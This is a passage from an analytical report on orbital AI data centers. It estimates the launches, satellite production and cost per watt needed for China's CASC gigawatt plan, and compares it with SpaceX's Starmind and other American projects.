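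### Other claims on the same rockets

China is building two large satellite internet constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, with about 13,000 and 15,000 satellites planned. Tianlong-3's makers promise to launch 36 such satellites at a time. Even so, the two constellations would need nearly 800 flights, more than a gigawatt of orbital data centers would need at Musk's figure. They also have a stronger claim to launches than CASC's data centers, because the national plan specifically provides for satellite internet and several rocket companies already have orders to launch such satellites.

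每日经济新闻 says the industry is at the stage of "satellites waiting for rockets" (星等箭). New rockets will therefore have customers as soon as they work, and a computing constellation will have to outbid those customers or get priority from the government.

The lunar programme needs far fewer flights but competes for the same factories. The national plan includes crewed lunar landings and a reusable heavy-lift rocket, according to CGTN. The Long March 10B is a commercial relative of the Long March 10, which China is developing to take people to the Moon. Each landing will need two Long March 10 launches, and each rocket uses three first stages similar to the 10B's. CASC is unlikely to let a data center delay the landing, which China wants to achieve before 2030.

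### Building the satellites

To build 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each between 2028 and 2030, CASC and its suppliers would have to complete about nine a day, each weighing more than five times as much as a Starlink V2 Mini. By comparison, China launched 223 satellites of all kinds in the first half of 2026, or about 1.2 a day. Providing the same total power with 10-kilowatt satellites like ADA Space's largest would require about 90 a day, though each would be much smaller.

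China is adding satellite factories. The spaceport city around the Hainan commercial launch site has an automated "super-factory" that assembles and tests satellites, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Accelerates Commercial Space Offensive with High-Density Launch Sorties and LEO Megaconstellations* (2026). If each factory could build 1,000 satellites a year, CASC would need more than three factories building nothing else for three years. Production could not start until someone had designed and flown a 100-kilowatt satellite.

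Testing could slow production as much as assembly does. Satellite makers normally put each new satellite in a vacuum chamber and heat and cool it to imitate conditions in orbit. If this took a week per satellite, producing 3,300 a year would require about 64 chambers. Companies that build in large numbers can test a sample instead of every satellite, but they first need enough experience in orbit to know that the sample is representative.

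The government is trying to make this equipment easier to share. On 6 December 2026, the national space agency published a first list of seven test platforms that commercial companies can use, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Just Rolled Out New Reusable Rocket Rules and Shared Testing Hubs* (2026). The platforms cover engines, structures, radiation, thermal-vacuum conditions and satellite assembly. The satellite maker MinoSpace is helping to build one of the centers, which will draw on MinoSpace's production line in Wuxi.

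The agency also released a framework of standards for reusable rockets the same day, covering everything from design to recovery and reuse, according to People's Daily's *China launches standards system for reusable carrier rockets* (2026). Many of the detailed standards still have to be written. Both measures follow an action plan for 2025 to 2027 that also promises a national fund for commercial space, according to HKU's *China targets 2027 milestone for its commercial space sector development* (2026). The two measures should help most with the quality and speed of production over several years, and a much larger programme would need such groundwork.

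### Launches needed each year to 2030

The table works backwards from a gigawatt in orbit at the end of 2030. It assumes that CASC starts with a few satellites in 2027 and expands as fast as its factories could plausibly allow, and that every flight carries 15 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit.

| Year | Computing power in orbit at year's end | 100-kilowatt satellites launched | Flights at 100 kW per tonne | Flights at 30 kW per tonne | Flights at 20 kW per tonne |
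|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 megawatts | 100 | 7 | 22 | 33 |
| 2028 | 100 megawatts | 900 | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| 2029 | 400 megawatts | 3,000 | 200 | 670 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000 megawatts | 6,000 | 400 | 1,330 | 2,000 |

If China's launches kept growing by 19% a year from the 2025 total, the country would make about 700 launches for all purposes between 2027 and 2030. Even at Musk's figure, launching the gigawatt would take nearly all of them, and each would have to use a 20-tonne rocket. At 20 kilowatts per tonne, it would take almost five times that total.

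The last year, 2030, would be the hardest: if each launch pad could handle one flight a week, CASC would need 8 to 38 pads for this work alone. The whole Hainan commercial site hosted 23 launches between its opening in November 2024 and late September 2026. Reusable boosters would not fully solve the production problem, because the rockets now flying recover only the first stage. CASC would still have to build a new upper stage for each of the 400 to 2,000 flights.

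The same method works for any announced project. Dividing the promised kilowatts by the specific power in kilowatts per tonne gives the mass, and dividing the mass by the tonnes each rocket carries to the chosen orbit gives the number of flights. A 50-megawatt project at 20 kilowatts per tonne, for example, would weigh 2,500 tonnes and need about 167 flights of 15 tonnes each.

The end of 2027 is the earliest useful date for checking CASC's progress. To meet the schedule in the table, CASC would have to put 10 megawatts in orbit within about a year, hundreds of times the power that all of China's computing satellites now supply to their chips. If it didn't reach 10 megawatts until the end of 2028, it would have to launch the remaining 990 megawatts in two years, with 330 to 1,650 flights each year.

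## Whether computing in orbit can cost less than on the ground

With current technology, an AI data center in orbit would cost roughly four to five times as much as one on the ground. To match the cost on the ground, an operator would have to build and launch satellites for a total of about $300 per kilogram, less than a tenth of what SpaceX charges per kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch alone.

Chips are the largest cost of computing on the ground and cost just as much in orbit, where operators must also pay for satellites. The usual argument that orbit must eventually become the cheapest place to compute omits both costs. Its premises are each at least partly true: sunlight in orbit is free and almost constant, power and land on Earth are running short, and launches keep getting cheaper.

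The costs below are in dollars per watt of power supplied to the computers. One dollar per watt is a billion dollars per gigawatt. Each cost covers five years, which is about how long both a satellite and an AI chip stay useful.

### How much free sunlight saves

A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost model from a research nonprofit. To supply the same power, an operator in orbit needs fewer panels and much less storage for the night.

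Drawing one watt for five years uses 43.8 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2.63 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other equipment might add a fifth, for a total of about $3.15. The chips and the servers around them cost $25.60 per watt in Forethought's model, about eight times as much.

Chips cost the same whether they are used in orbit or on the ground, because they come from the same factories. Forethought estimates that a data center on the power grid costs $37.60 per watt over five years. Even if an orbital operator got everything except the chips for free, computing would be only about a third cheaper than on the ground. If chips in orbit did 10% less work than chips on the ground because of pauses or errors, the loss would be worth $2.56 per watt, nearly as much as five years of electricity.

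Van Berkel puts computing hardware at 35 to 40% of the cost of constructing a data center. Its share of the long-run cost is higher, because a building can last 20 years and house several generations of chips.

### Whether power and land are running short

In the United States, new data centers can wait years for a grid connection, but companies can avoid the wait by generating their own power. Forethought estimates that a site with solar panels and gas backup would cost $36.80 per watt over five years, slightly less than a site on the grid. With only batteries for backup, it would cost $42.50. Staying on the ground without a grid connection would therefore add at most about $5 per watt.

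A stronger argument for computing in orbit is that companies may be unable to build enough data centers on the ground. 钛媒体's *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？*, published in December 2026, suggests that companies may go to orbit even at three times the cost. If chip factories keep expanding while data centers on the ground cannot, orbit becomes the main place to use the extra chips. That could happen in the United States, but China's data centers are short of chips.

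### What launching adds

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or $3,360 per kilogram, according to Turyshev. Forethought uses $1,500 per kilogram as today's price, which is closer to Google's estimate of about $1,800 for the larger Falcon Heavy.

Chinese launches cost more than Falcon 9 launches, at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $14,800) per kilogram, according to 谢鹰 (2026) in *太空算力无需复刻马斯克，中国走通导遥渐进天地协同之路*. The next reusable rockets should lower the price to about 20,000 yuan ($2,960) in the near term, according to Zhang Yushuo in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, a report on a July 2026 roundtable of industry executives. That would roughly match what Falcon 9 customers pay now.

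The launch cost per watt is the launch price per kilogram divided by the watts each kilogram supplies. At 50 watts per kilogram, a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram adds $30 per watt, and a price of $200 per kilogram adds $4.

| Launch price per kilogram | 20 watts per kilogram | 50 watts per kilogram | 100 watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,400 (low end of current Chinese prices) | $370 | $148 | $74 |
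| $2,960 (near-term Chinese target) | $148 | $59 | $30 |
| $1,500 | $75 | $30 | $15 |
| $200 | $10 | $4 | $2 |

The power per kilogram assumed in the middle column is fairly optimistic, since Turyshev's engineering study supports only 17 to 29 watts. The launch prices are also for orbits that are easier to reach than a dawn-dusk orbit. If a rocket can carry a quarter less to a dawn-dusk orbit, each kilogram costs a third more to launch.

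Google's researchers calculated that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If that trend continued, the price would fall from $1,800 to $200 after almost ten more doublings, which would raise the total mass launched from about 400 tonnes to 370,000. SpaceX's Starship rocket could carry that much in about 1,800 flights, and at 180 flights a year the price would reach $200 around 2035. The researchers warn that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

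Forethought instead works from the cost of the rocket. A Starship that cost $90 million to build and flew once would put cargo in orbit for about $475 per kilogram. Using the booster ten times would cut that to $228, and using both stages ten times would cut it to $93. Fuel and ground operations set a minimum of about $13, so prices could in principle fall much further. But the Chinese rockets that have flown so far recover only the booster, and Forethought expects the Long March 9, China's closest equivalent to Starship, to fly no earlier than 2030 to 2033.

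### A simple cost per watt

The cost of the satellite may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of launching it. The satellite maker Xue Xiaobu said at the roundtable that a traditional one-tonne communications satellite costs 200 to 300 million yuan to build. The industry wants to cut the cost of a satellite to tens of millions of yuan soon and to less than 10 million later. Cooling equipment makes up close to 30% of the cost of building a computing satellite, compared with 10 to 15% for a conventional one.

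The table compares computing on the ground with two cases in orbit, both at 50 watts per kilogram. In the near-term case, a one-tonne satellite costs 20 million yuan to build and another 20 million to launch. In the long-term case, it costs 5 million yuan to build and $200 per kilogram to launch.

| Cost per watt over five years | Ground | Orbit, near term | Orbit, long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $26 | $26 | $26 |
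| Building, power plant and cooling plant | $5 | – | – |
| Electricity, including cooling | $3 | – | – |
| Staff, repairs and taxes | $1.50 | – | – |
| Satellite without its computers | – | $59 | $15 |
| Launch | – | $59 | $4 |
| Extra satellites to make up for failed chips | – | $47 | $7.50 |
| Ground stations | – | $1 | $1 |
| Total | about $35 | about $192 | about $53 |

The ground figures are based on an assumed facility cost of $20 per watt and a 20-year life, so a quarter of that cost falls in each five-year period. The extra satellites are included because Forethought estimates that an orbital operator loses about 9% of its computing power to failures each year, which means buying and launching about 40% more non-chip hardware.

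Ground stations add little to the cost per watt only when a network as large as a gigawatt shares them. Turyshev puts the cost of a laser ground station at $5 million to $50 million. Twenty of the most expensive would cost $1 billion, which adds $1 per watt to a gigawatt network but $100 per watt to a 10-megawatt one. The first orbital data centers will therefore find it harder to compete than later ones, unless they rent capacity on someone else's network.

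Even in the long-term case, orbit costs 50% more than the ground. To break even, the satellite and its launch together would have to cost about $6.20 per watt, or $310 per kilogram at 50 watts per kilogram. Including interest at 8% a year would raise the limit to about $390 per kilogram, because a ground facility ties up money for longer. At 25 watts per kilogram, which is closer to Turyshev's range, the limit per kilogram would be half as high.

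If launching cost $200 per kilogram, the $310 limit would leave $110 per kilogram for the satellite. A one-tonne satellite could then cost no more than about 740,000 yuan, which is below even the Chinese industry's long-term goal. Xue wants to standardize the parts, as electric car makers do. That is probably the right model, since no satellite maker has come near such prices.

### What the published models find

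Orbit looks cheaper in most published models when they leave out the cost of the satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google compare only the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the price of electricity, and they say this is not a full economic analysis. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs about $810 per kilowatt per year over a five-year life, while American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for power. But the $810 is per kilowatt of panel capacity, and on Turyshev's allowances a computer needs about 1.7 watts of new panels for each watt it uses. Launch would then cost nearly $1,400 per year for each kilowatt the computer uses, which is still within the range of American power prices.

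Van Berkel also estimates the cost of the launch but not of the satellite. At Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of capacity would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 to $60 billion to build a gigawatt data center on the ground. Van Berkel does not find it credible that training the largest models in orbit will be cost-effective within three years, and considers even ten years optimistic.

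Forethought's model, which includes the cost of the satellite, puts a gigawatt of computing in orbit at $48.2 billion over five years if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground at about $100 per kilogram. The $100 and $50 cases also assume that engineers make the computers 17% and 54% lighter, respectively. In the $100 case, only $9.40 per watt is left for satellites, launches and replacements after paying for the chips. SpaceX, which mass-produces satellites, may be able to meet that budget, but Chinese makers are much further from it.

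Turyshev asks how much an operator could afford to pay for building and launching a satellite combined. If a ground facility costs $10 to $40 per watt without its chips, and a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit is $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The ground facility could outlast four generations of satellites, which lowers the limit, but its operator must also pay for electricity, which raises it. Spreading the facility's cost over 20 years and adding $3 per watt for electricity gives a limit of about $140 to $325 per kilogram, excluding interest.

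Early failures would lower that limit further. Turyshev calculates that if satellites failed at a rate of 10% a year, each unit of computing delivered over five years would cost 27% more.

The least favorable estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that studies chips and data centers. It puts the cost of computing in orbit at 4.4 times the cost on the ground with current technology, according to 虎嗅网's *免费能源的代价，太空算力基础设施成本是地面17倍* (2026). Infrastructure costs $6.29 per hour for each AI chip in orbit and $0.36 on the ground. These figures imply that chips and other shared costs add about $1.40 an hour in both places. Infrastructure for a 30.5-kilowatt satellite unit costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. That is about $100 per watt, close to the $118 for satellite and launch in the near-term case above.

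| Estimate | What has to happen for orbit to match the ground | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch price of $200 per kilogram, ignoring the cost of satellites | About 2035 |
| Forethought | Launch cost of $100 per kilogram and somewhat lighter computers | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
| Turyshev | Launching and building for $250 to $1,000 per kilogram combined | No date |
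| SemiAnalysis | Cheaper launches and satellites | About 2040 |

Forethought's dates assume that AI does not transform the economy first. If AI greatly sped up engineering and manufacturing, satellites could get cheaper sooner, but power plants and data centers on the ground could too.

### Musk's two to three years

Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest", according to Fortune (2026). In early February he again predicted two to three years, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), a CNN article. Van Berkel dates the forecast to October 2025, which is probably a mistake. With either date, orbit would have to become the cheapest place by about the beginning of 2029 for the forecast to hold.

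Deutsche Bank estimates that orbital data centers will not come close to matching the cost of those on the ground until "well into the 2030s", CNN reported. The bank expects small trials in 2027 and 2028 and, if they succeed, networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites in the 2030s, according to Reuters.

The bank's date is more realistic. For Musk to be right, SpaceX would have about two years to fly both of Starship's stages many times and start mass-producing a new kind of satellite at a very low price. Musk also has a financial interest in the forecast, because SpaceX would sell the launches, the satellites and the computing. SpaceX was more careful in the filing for its share sale. It warned investors that its plan to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year "involves unproven or new innovations" and that the timeline might be impossible to determine, as van Berkel notes.

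### Cheap power on the ground in China

The case for orbit is weaker in China, where operators can instead build data centers beside wind farms. Under a national programme begun in 2022, 东数西算 ("eastern data, western computing"), the government steers data centers towards regions with plentiful power, such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

In Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision has opened the first 120 megawatts of an AI campus, and large Chinese technology companies have taken all of that capacity. Envision plans to expand the campus to more than 2 gigawatts, with about 80% of the electricity coming directly from nearby wind farms, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX хоче перенести центри ШІ в космос* (2026). It wants to build up to 5 gigawatts of such desert sites by 2030, which is up to five times the capacity CASC plans to have in orbit by then.

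Envision says its design cuts energy costs by more than 40%. If that lowered the price of electricity from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3.6, five years of electricity would cost about $1.60 per watt. Launching a satellite with 50 watts of power per kilogram would cost 37 times as much per watt, even at China's near-term target price. A Chinese data center may also cost less to build than the American ones on which most of the cost models are based. Turyshev cautions that the comparison needs local prices outside the United States. In China, those prices would probably favor data centers on the ground.

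Li Ye, who heads the secretariat of an industrial technology association in Shanghai, argued at the roundtable that the city has too little renewable power for its data centers. The local shortage is real, but Shanghai's companies can rent computers in Inner Mongolia and connect to them by optical cable. A signal takes roughly 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through a cable and back, which is within the range of delays for a satellite in low orbit.

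### Chinese experts who would not copy SpaceX

谢鹰 argues that Musk's plan depends on three things China lacks: cheap reusable rockets, a mature supply of powerful chips for satellites and a large satellite internet network. 谢鹰 estimates that China is more than five years behind in rockets, two to three years behind in chips and six to eight years behind in the size of its satellite networks, and recommends first adding small computers to communication, navigation and observation satellites, while keeping the core of the system on the ground even in the long run.

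Those gaps are one commentator's estimates, but the prices support the advice. At 50 watts per kilogram, a one-gigawatt system would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it at 50,000 yuan per kilogram would cost 1 trillion yuan, about 17 times the credit lines that Orbital Chenguang has announced.

Shen Yingchun, an economist at Beihang University in Beijing, also thinks China should not copy SpaceX, but for a different reason. She told Beijing Daily that the American model is good at using the market to cut costs, while China is good at using the state to build at scale (Zhang Tong, 2026, *Why SpaceX may not be a model for Chinese companies to copy*). In this view, China should build its satellite networks first and cut costs later.

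Shen was talking about commercial space in general, where the approach makes some sense. A satellite internet network has to cover a whole region before it is much use, so somebody has to pay for the early satellites. But a computing satellite can work on its own, and customers can already buy the same service on the ground. Building a gigawatt of capacity before costs fall would mean paying the highest prices for satellites that wear out in about five years.

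### Replies from the industry

The Beijing Astro-future Institute aims to match ground costs between 2028 and 2030. Based on the figures above, it would need to build and launch satellites for about $6 per watt to do that. At China's near-term target launch price, launching alone would cost nearly ten times that much.

Chinese launch prices could fall quickly once the new rockets fly often. Google's researchers found that SpaceX's prices fell 20% each time the total cargo it had launched doubled. If Chinese prices followed the same trend, however, going from $2,960 to $200 per kilogram would take 12 doublings, or more than 4,000 times as much total cargo as the rockets had carried when the price reached $2,960. A much larger, fully reusable rocket could shorten the process, though probably not before 2030.

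Subsidies could make the institute's goal look closer than it is. Li suggested extending the "computing vouchers" that Chinese governments already give to AI users on the ground to cover computing in orbit. Vouchers would help companies find their first customers, but they lower only the price customers pay. The institute's spending per watt is therefore a better measure of whether it has reached its goal than the prices it charges.

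Cost per watt is the wrong test for processing data collected in space, because a cheaper computer on the ground is no use if the data reach it too late. Xie Hongjun of the rocket company i-Space told the roundtable that a radar satellite could detect ground movement on board and warn of a landslide hours earlier than if it first sent its raw data down.

Such a service can also be worth launching at Chinese prices. Suppose a 1-kilowatt computer, with its share of the panels and radiators, adds 50 kilograms to a radar satellite. At 100,000 yuan per kilogram, launching the extra weight would cost 5 million yuan, or about $740,000. That is far too much for a kilowatt of ordinary computing, but a government might well pay it for earlier landslide warnings across a mountainous province. Turyshev likewise expects processing on observation and communication satellites to pay off before computing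 for users on the ground does.

But this market is much smaller than a gigawatt, and there is no settled way to charge for the service. Li said that pricing per token, which is common on the ground, may not suit satellites that handle both short bursts of work and long jobs. Ling said Shanghai's Xingshu network plans to charge by the hour and hopes to attract energy, shipping and finance companies. By SemiAnalysis's figures, providing one AI chip for an hour costs about $7.70 in orbit and $1.75 on the ground. A shipping company might pay the difference to find a vessel sooner, but it would have no reason to do so for ordinary office work.

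## How the Chinese and American projects compare

China has more computing satellites in orbit than the United States, and Chinese operators have tried more kinds of work on theirs. American companies have more money, a much larger rocket and designs for far more powerful satellites. CASC has not yet flown anything for its gigawatt plan, so the Chinese side of any comparison is almost entirely other organisations' projects.

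### The race in the headlines

The first twelve Three-Body satellites went up before Musk began talking about computing in space, in the autumn of 2025. They had already been in orbit for eight months in January, when Reuters' headline presented CASC's statement as a challenge to SpaceX. Dossett (2026), in *China joins race to develop space-based data centers with 5-year plan*, nevertheless wrote that China seemed to be "getting in on the race".

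SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for its own network on 30 January 2026. This was the day after CASC spoke, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The application's file number contains the date 8 January, so SpaceX had probably begun the paperwork three weeks earlier. CASC could not have been responding to an application that nobody outside SpaceX had seen, and SpaceX could not have planned a million satellites in a day. CASC may well have been responding to Musk's earlier remarks, but the two plans seem to have developed in parallel.

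### SpaceX's license and its satellite

SpaceX calls its program Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the FCC licensed it to launch up to a million satellites, at heights of 500 to 1,002 km. SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The FCC did not require a bond, which SpaceX would have forfeited if it missed its deadlines (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). The license is therefore weak evidence of how many satellites SpaceX will build.

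The first design, AI1, would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. That is about what one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*. Musk presented the design in June, days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, so he had a strong reason to make it look good.

SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives the satellite a height of 20 meters, a wingspan of 70 meters and 70 kilowatts per ton. The size is plausible, because Turyshev's assumptions imply about 840 square meters of solar array for 150 kilowatts, and a rectangle of 20 by 70 meters covers 1,400. The weight is harder to believe. If the 70 kilowatts refers to peak power, the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, whereas Turyshev's range implies 5 to 9. SpaceX's figure is still well below the 100 kilowatts per ton that Musk gave earlier. Nobody has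 yet shed 150 kilowatts of heat from one satellite, which is about twice the capacity of the International Space Station's main cooling loops.

Notebookcheck reported that the first prototypes were due in early 2027. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to begin making thousands of AI satellites "as soon as late 2027".

### What Starship changes

Starship, the rocket that is supposed to carry them, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It reached orbit again on its next flight, in November, and the launch tower's arms caught the returning spacecraft, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico. The catch still matters because the spacecraft is the rocket's upper stage, which the Chinese rockets now flying throw away.

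Each of the two flights deployed 26 Starlink V3 satellites. A Starship carrying 26 AI1 satellites instead would add about 3.1 megawatts of average computing power, so a gigawatt would take about 320 flights. With a capacity of 12 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit, CASC's Long March 10B could carry at most five satellites of AI1's stated weight, or 0.6 megawatts. To reach that figure, Chinese satellite makers would also have to match AI1's power at the same weight.

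By Canales' calculation, SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year at three sites. If every launch carried only AI1 satellites, SpaceX could put up a gigawatt in a little over two years. But Starship's two orbital flights were about seven weeks apart, and at that pace it would take 40 years. SpaceX also needs Starship to launch its internet satellites.

SpaceX's larger goals are much further away. At 145 flights a year and 26 satellites a flight, it would need more than 130 years to launch the half million satellites due by 2038. To add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, its other goal, it would have to launch about 830,000 AI1 satellites annually, which it told investors "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. Canales used to work for Viasat, a competitor whose objection to the license was rejected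 by the FCC, but the launch numbers support some of Canales's caution. Larger loads per flight would help, but not nearly enough to reach a million satellites.

### The other American companies

Google's Suncatcher project is testing chips in orbit. Its first prototype launched in October 2026, and Google plans to launch a second by early 2027. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) gives a later date, 2027, for the first launch. Google has its own AI chips and a huge number of users, but its partner Planet builds the prototype satellites.

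The start-up Starcloud flew the Nvidia H100 that trained a small language model in orbit. By March 2026 it had applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites, according to Marcy. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had applied for 51,600 by then, under the name Project Sunrise. Applications of this size are mainly claims to a future business, especially in the case of Starcloud, which has flown only a test.

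Cowboy Space, a smaller company with offices in California and Washington State, plans to fly a cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips in April 2027. The cluster would process weather data under an agreement with the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, and run a paid job for an AI company that Cowboy Space has not named. In a ground test that simulated conditions in space, the company cut one weather-processing task from 12 hours to 35 seconds, its chief operating officer, Joe Yaffe, told China Daily (*AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum*, 2026). The speedup probably reflects the chips and software more than any advantage of orbit, because the same computer would be just as fast in an ordinary data center. The mission could be more informative, but Cowboy Space has not said how many chips it will fly. A full rack of them draws about 120 kilowatts, and a single unit only a few.

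### The projects on the same measures

The table gives the latest known figure for each measure, with its date. It separates SpaceX from the other American companies because SpaceX's plans are much larger.

| Measure | Chinese projects | SpaceX | Other American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing satellites in orbit | 22 in the Three-Body and Star Compute programmes (October 2026), and at least 9 others | No AI1 satellites (December 2026) | At least 2: Starcloud (2025) and Google (October 2026) |
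| Power per satellite | Cooling for 10 kilowatts on the largest (November 2026) | 120 kilowatts on average, in design (June 2026) | Less than 1 kilowatt for Starcloud's H100 (2025) |
| Chips flown | Unnamed chips totalling 32 petaflops on one satellite (October 2026); a MetaX processor (July 2026) | None on an AI1 satellite | Nvidia H100 (2025); Google's own AI chips (October 2026) |
| Satellites applied for | 60 approved for ADA Space (May 2026) | 1,000,000, licensed (November 2026) | Starcloud 88,000; Blue Origin 51,600 (March 2026) |
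| Money committed | $8.4 billion in bank credit lines for Orbital Chenguang (April 2026) | $19.6 billion of capital spending by the whole company (third quarter of 2026) | No comparable figure |
| Launch capacity | 70 launches by all Chinese rockets (January to September 2026) | 12 to 16 Falcon 9 launches a month (2025); 2 Starship flights to orbit (2026) | Blue Origin has its own large rocket |
| Next dated milestone | Two high-power satellites from Zhongke Tiansuan and partners, by March 2027 | First AI1 prototypes, early 2027 | Google's second prototype, early 2027; Cowboy Space's mission, April 2027 |

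The numbers of satellites applied for are the least comparable figures. American companies can ask the FCC to approve an entire future network at once, while China's planning commission has approved ADA Space's satellites in small batches. The gap between a million American satellites and 60 Chinese ones mostly reflects that difference in procedure. The five largest Chinese programmes have announced about 6,100 satellites in total, which is a fairer figure to compare with the American applications, though still a small one.

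The two projects' funding is also hard to compare. SpaceX's capital spending in a single quarter was more than twice Orbital Chenguang's credit lines, and the company expects to spend $35 to $40 billion in the next quarter, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). But that spending covers rockets, Starlink and data centers on the ground, and SpaceX does not give a separate figure for Starmind. Orbital Chenguang's credit lines only allow it to apply for loans. SpaceX clearly has far more money available, but neither figure shows how much either company has spent on computing in orbit.

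### Data from space or work from the ground

Chinese researchers often say that China wants to process data where satellites collect them, while SpaceX wants to move computing into orbit because Earth is running short of power and sites. Ling drew this contrast when discussing Shanghai's Xingshu network, and the policy paper in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal describes China's purpose similarly.

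The contrast is accurate for SpaceX. The company told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it wanted the satellites to "meet the surging demand for AI computing capacity". The Starmind page promises computing "for Earth", with the results sent down through the Starlink network. Observation data is not an important part of either document.

The description also fits most of the small satellites China has flown, including PEGA-SUS1. According to China Daily, this experimental satellite was launched on 20 September 2026 to combine communications, sensing and computing.

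CASC, the Beijing institute and ADA Space, which have the largest Chinese projects, all plan to process work sent up from the ground, so they want to sell the same service as SpaceX.

Some American work, such as Cowboy Space's weather job, is closer to the purpose supposedly specific to the Chinese project. Deepak Sachdeva, whom the organisers of a September conference identified as chief information officer of the US Air Force, recommended starting with trials related to reconnaissance. He did not think orbital computing was fully ready for demanding operations, but he expected it to be in 12 to 18 months.

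A project's purpose depends more on its size than on whether it is Chinese or American, because any operator that wants to use hundreds of megawatts has to find customers on the ground.

### One company or an alliance

SpaceX names three requirements for gigawatt-scale computing in space: lifting enough mass, steady sunlight and AI chips. Starship provides the lift, and AI1 is designed for a sun-synchronous orbit, a type that includes dawn-dusk orbits. SpaceX plans to make chips with Tesla, Musk's car company, in a factory called Terafab. Until Terafab produces chips, AI1 can carry those from other makers. Starlink would connect the satellites with the ground.

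The advantage is that one management can settle conflicts between the parts. If folding the radiator differently would let four more satellites fit in a Starship, SpaceX can change the satellite, the rocket or both without renegotiating a contract. SpaceX also has an AI segment that already builds data centers and rents their computing power to other companies. According to Boucher, that segment earned more revenue than Starlink in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could offer the same customers computing in orbit and keep running their work on the ground if the satellites failed.

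A Chinese group that wanted to do the same would need a rocket maker, a satellite maker, a chip designer with a production slot at SMIC, an operator of relay satellites and a company with AI customers. CASC makes rockets and satellites and has assembled a space station, so it is also partly integrated. But it doesn't make advanced AI chips and isn't known to sell computing.

While its satellites are small, the alliance has the advantage of risking less on any one design. If Starship were grounded for a year, most of SpaceX's plan would stop, because AI1 depends on a very large, cheap rocket. Chinese satellite makers can switch between several rockets for their small satellites and try different chips and cooling systems. Universities can also work on shared software and standards that no single company would pay for.

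Tom's Hardware contrasts Beijing's innovation center, where companies work together, with SpaceX and Blue Origin, which each work alone. Its headline called the Beijing alliance "forced", but the article gives no evidence of compulsion, and the center described its 108 members as prospective. A more realistic worry is that members may share standards but keep their best engineers and their money for their own constellations. SpaceX's organization looks better suited to building a gigawatt of capacity, provided that Starship works.

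### Who is ahead

China is ahead in what is already in orbit. ADA Space says its programme, including the twelve shared satellites, has about 50 POPS of computing capacity, equal to roughly 25 H100 chips. The known American satellites probably have the equivalent of a handful of H100s. Chinese operators also have more experience of updating models in orbit, sharing tasks between satellites and letting outside users submit work.

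A single satellite could erase that lead. An AI1 satellite with 120 kilowatts could run about 94 H100 chips, nearly four times ADA Space's total, and newer chips are considerably more efficient. But a prototype may carry less than the full load and may not work the first time.

The United States is well ahead in the capacity to build a gigawatt of orbital data centers, mainly because SpaceX has the larger rocket, far more money and better access to chips. SpaceX's lead would shrink if Starship took years to reach a high flight rate, but China would still have to build a comparable rocket and get enough chips.

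People in the business are less certain. Sachdeva thought China might deploy faster because American development cycles are longer. Yaffe said people talk about the United States being "way ahead", but China "has done a lot in this area". Both men were answering a Chinese state newspaper's questions about China, and Yaffe's company benefits if Americans feel pressed to invest. The record so far gives only mixed support for Sachdeva's view, since Zhejiang Lab launched its first satellites quickly but missed its target of 50 by the end of 2025.

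Neither side has a binding deadline to finish by 2030. CASC promised only to "plan and promote" its infrastructure in that period, and SpaceX could keep its license by launching a single satellite three years later.

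## Orbital slots, debris, law and security

Chinese organisations filed for radio frequencies for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025, but nobody has publicly identified a computing constellation among them. To carry out its own plan, CASC will need frequencies, several Chinese permits and a way to dispose of thousands of large satellites. Disposal will probably be the hardest of these, because the Beijing institute and ADA Space both plan to use altitudes where debris can stay in orbit for decades.

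### Permits in China

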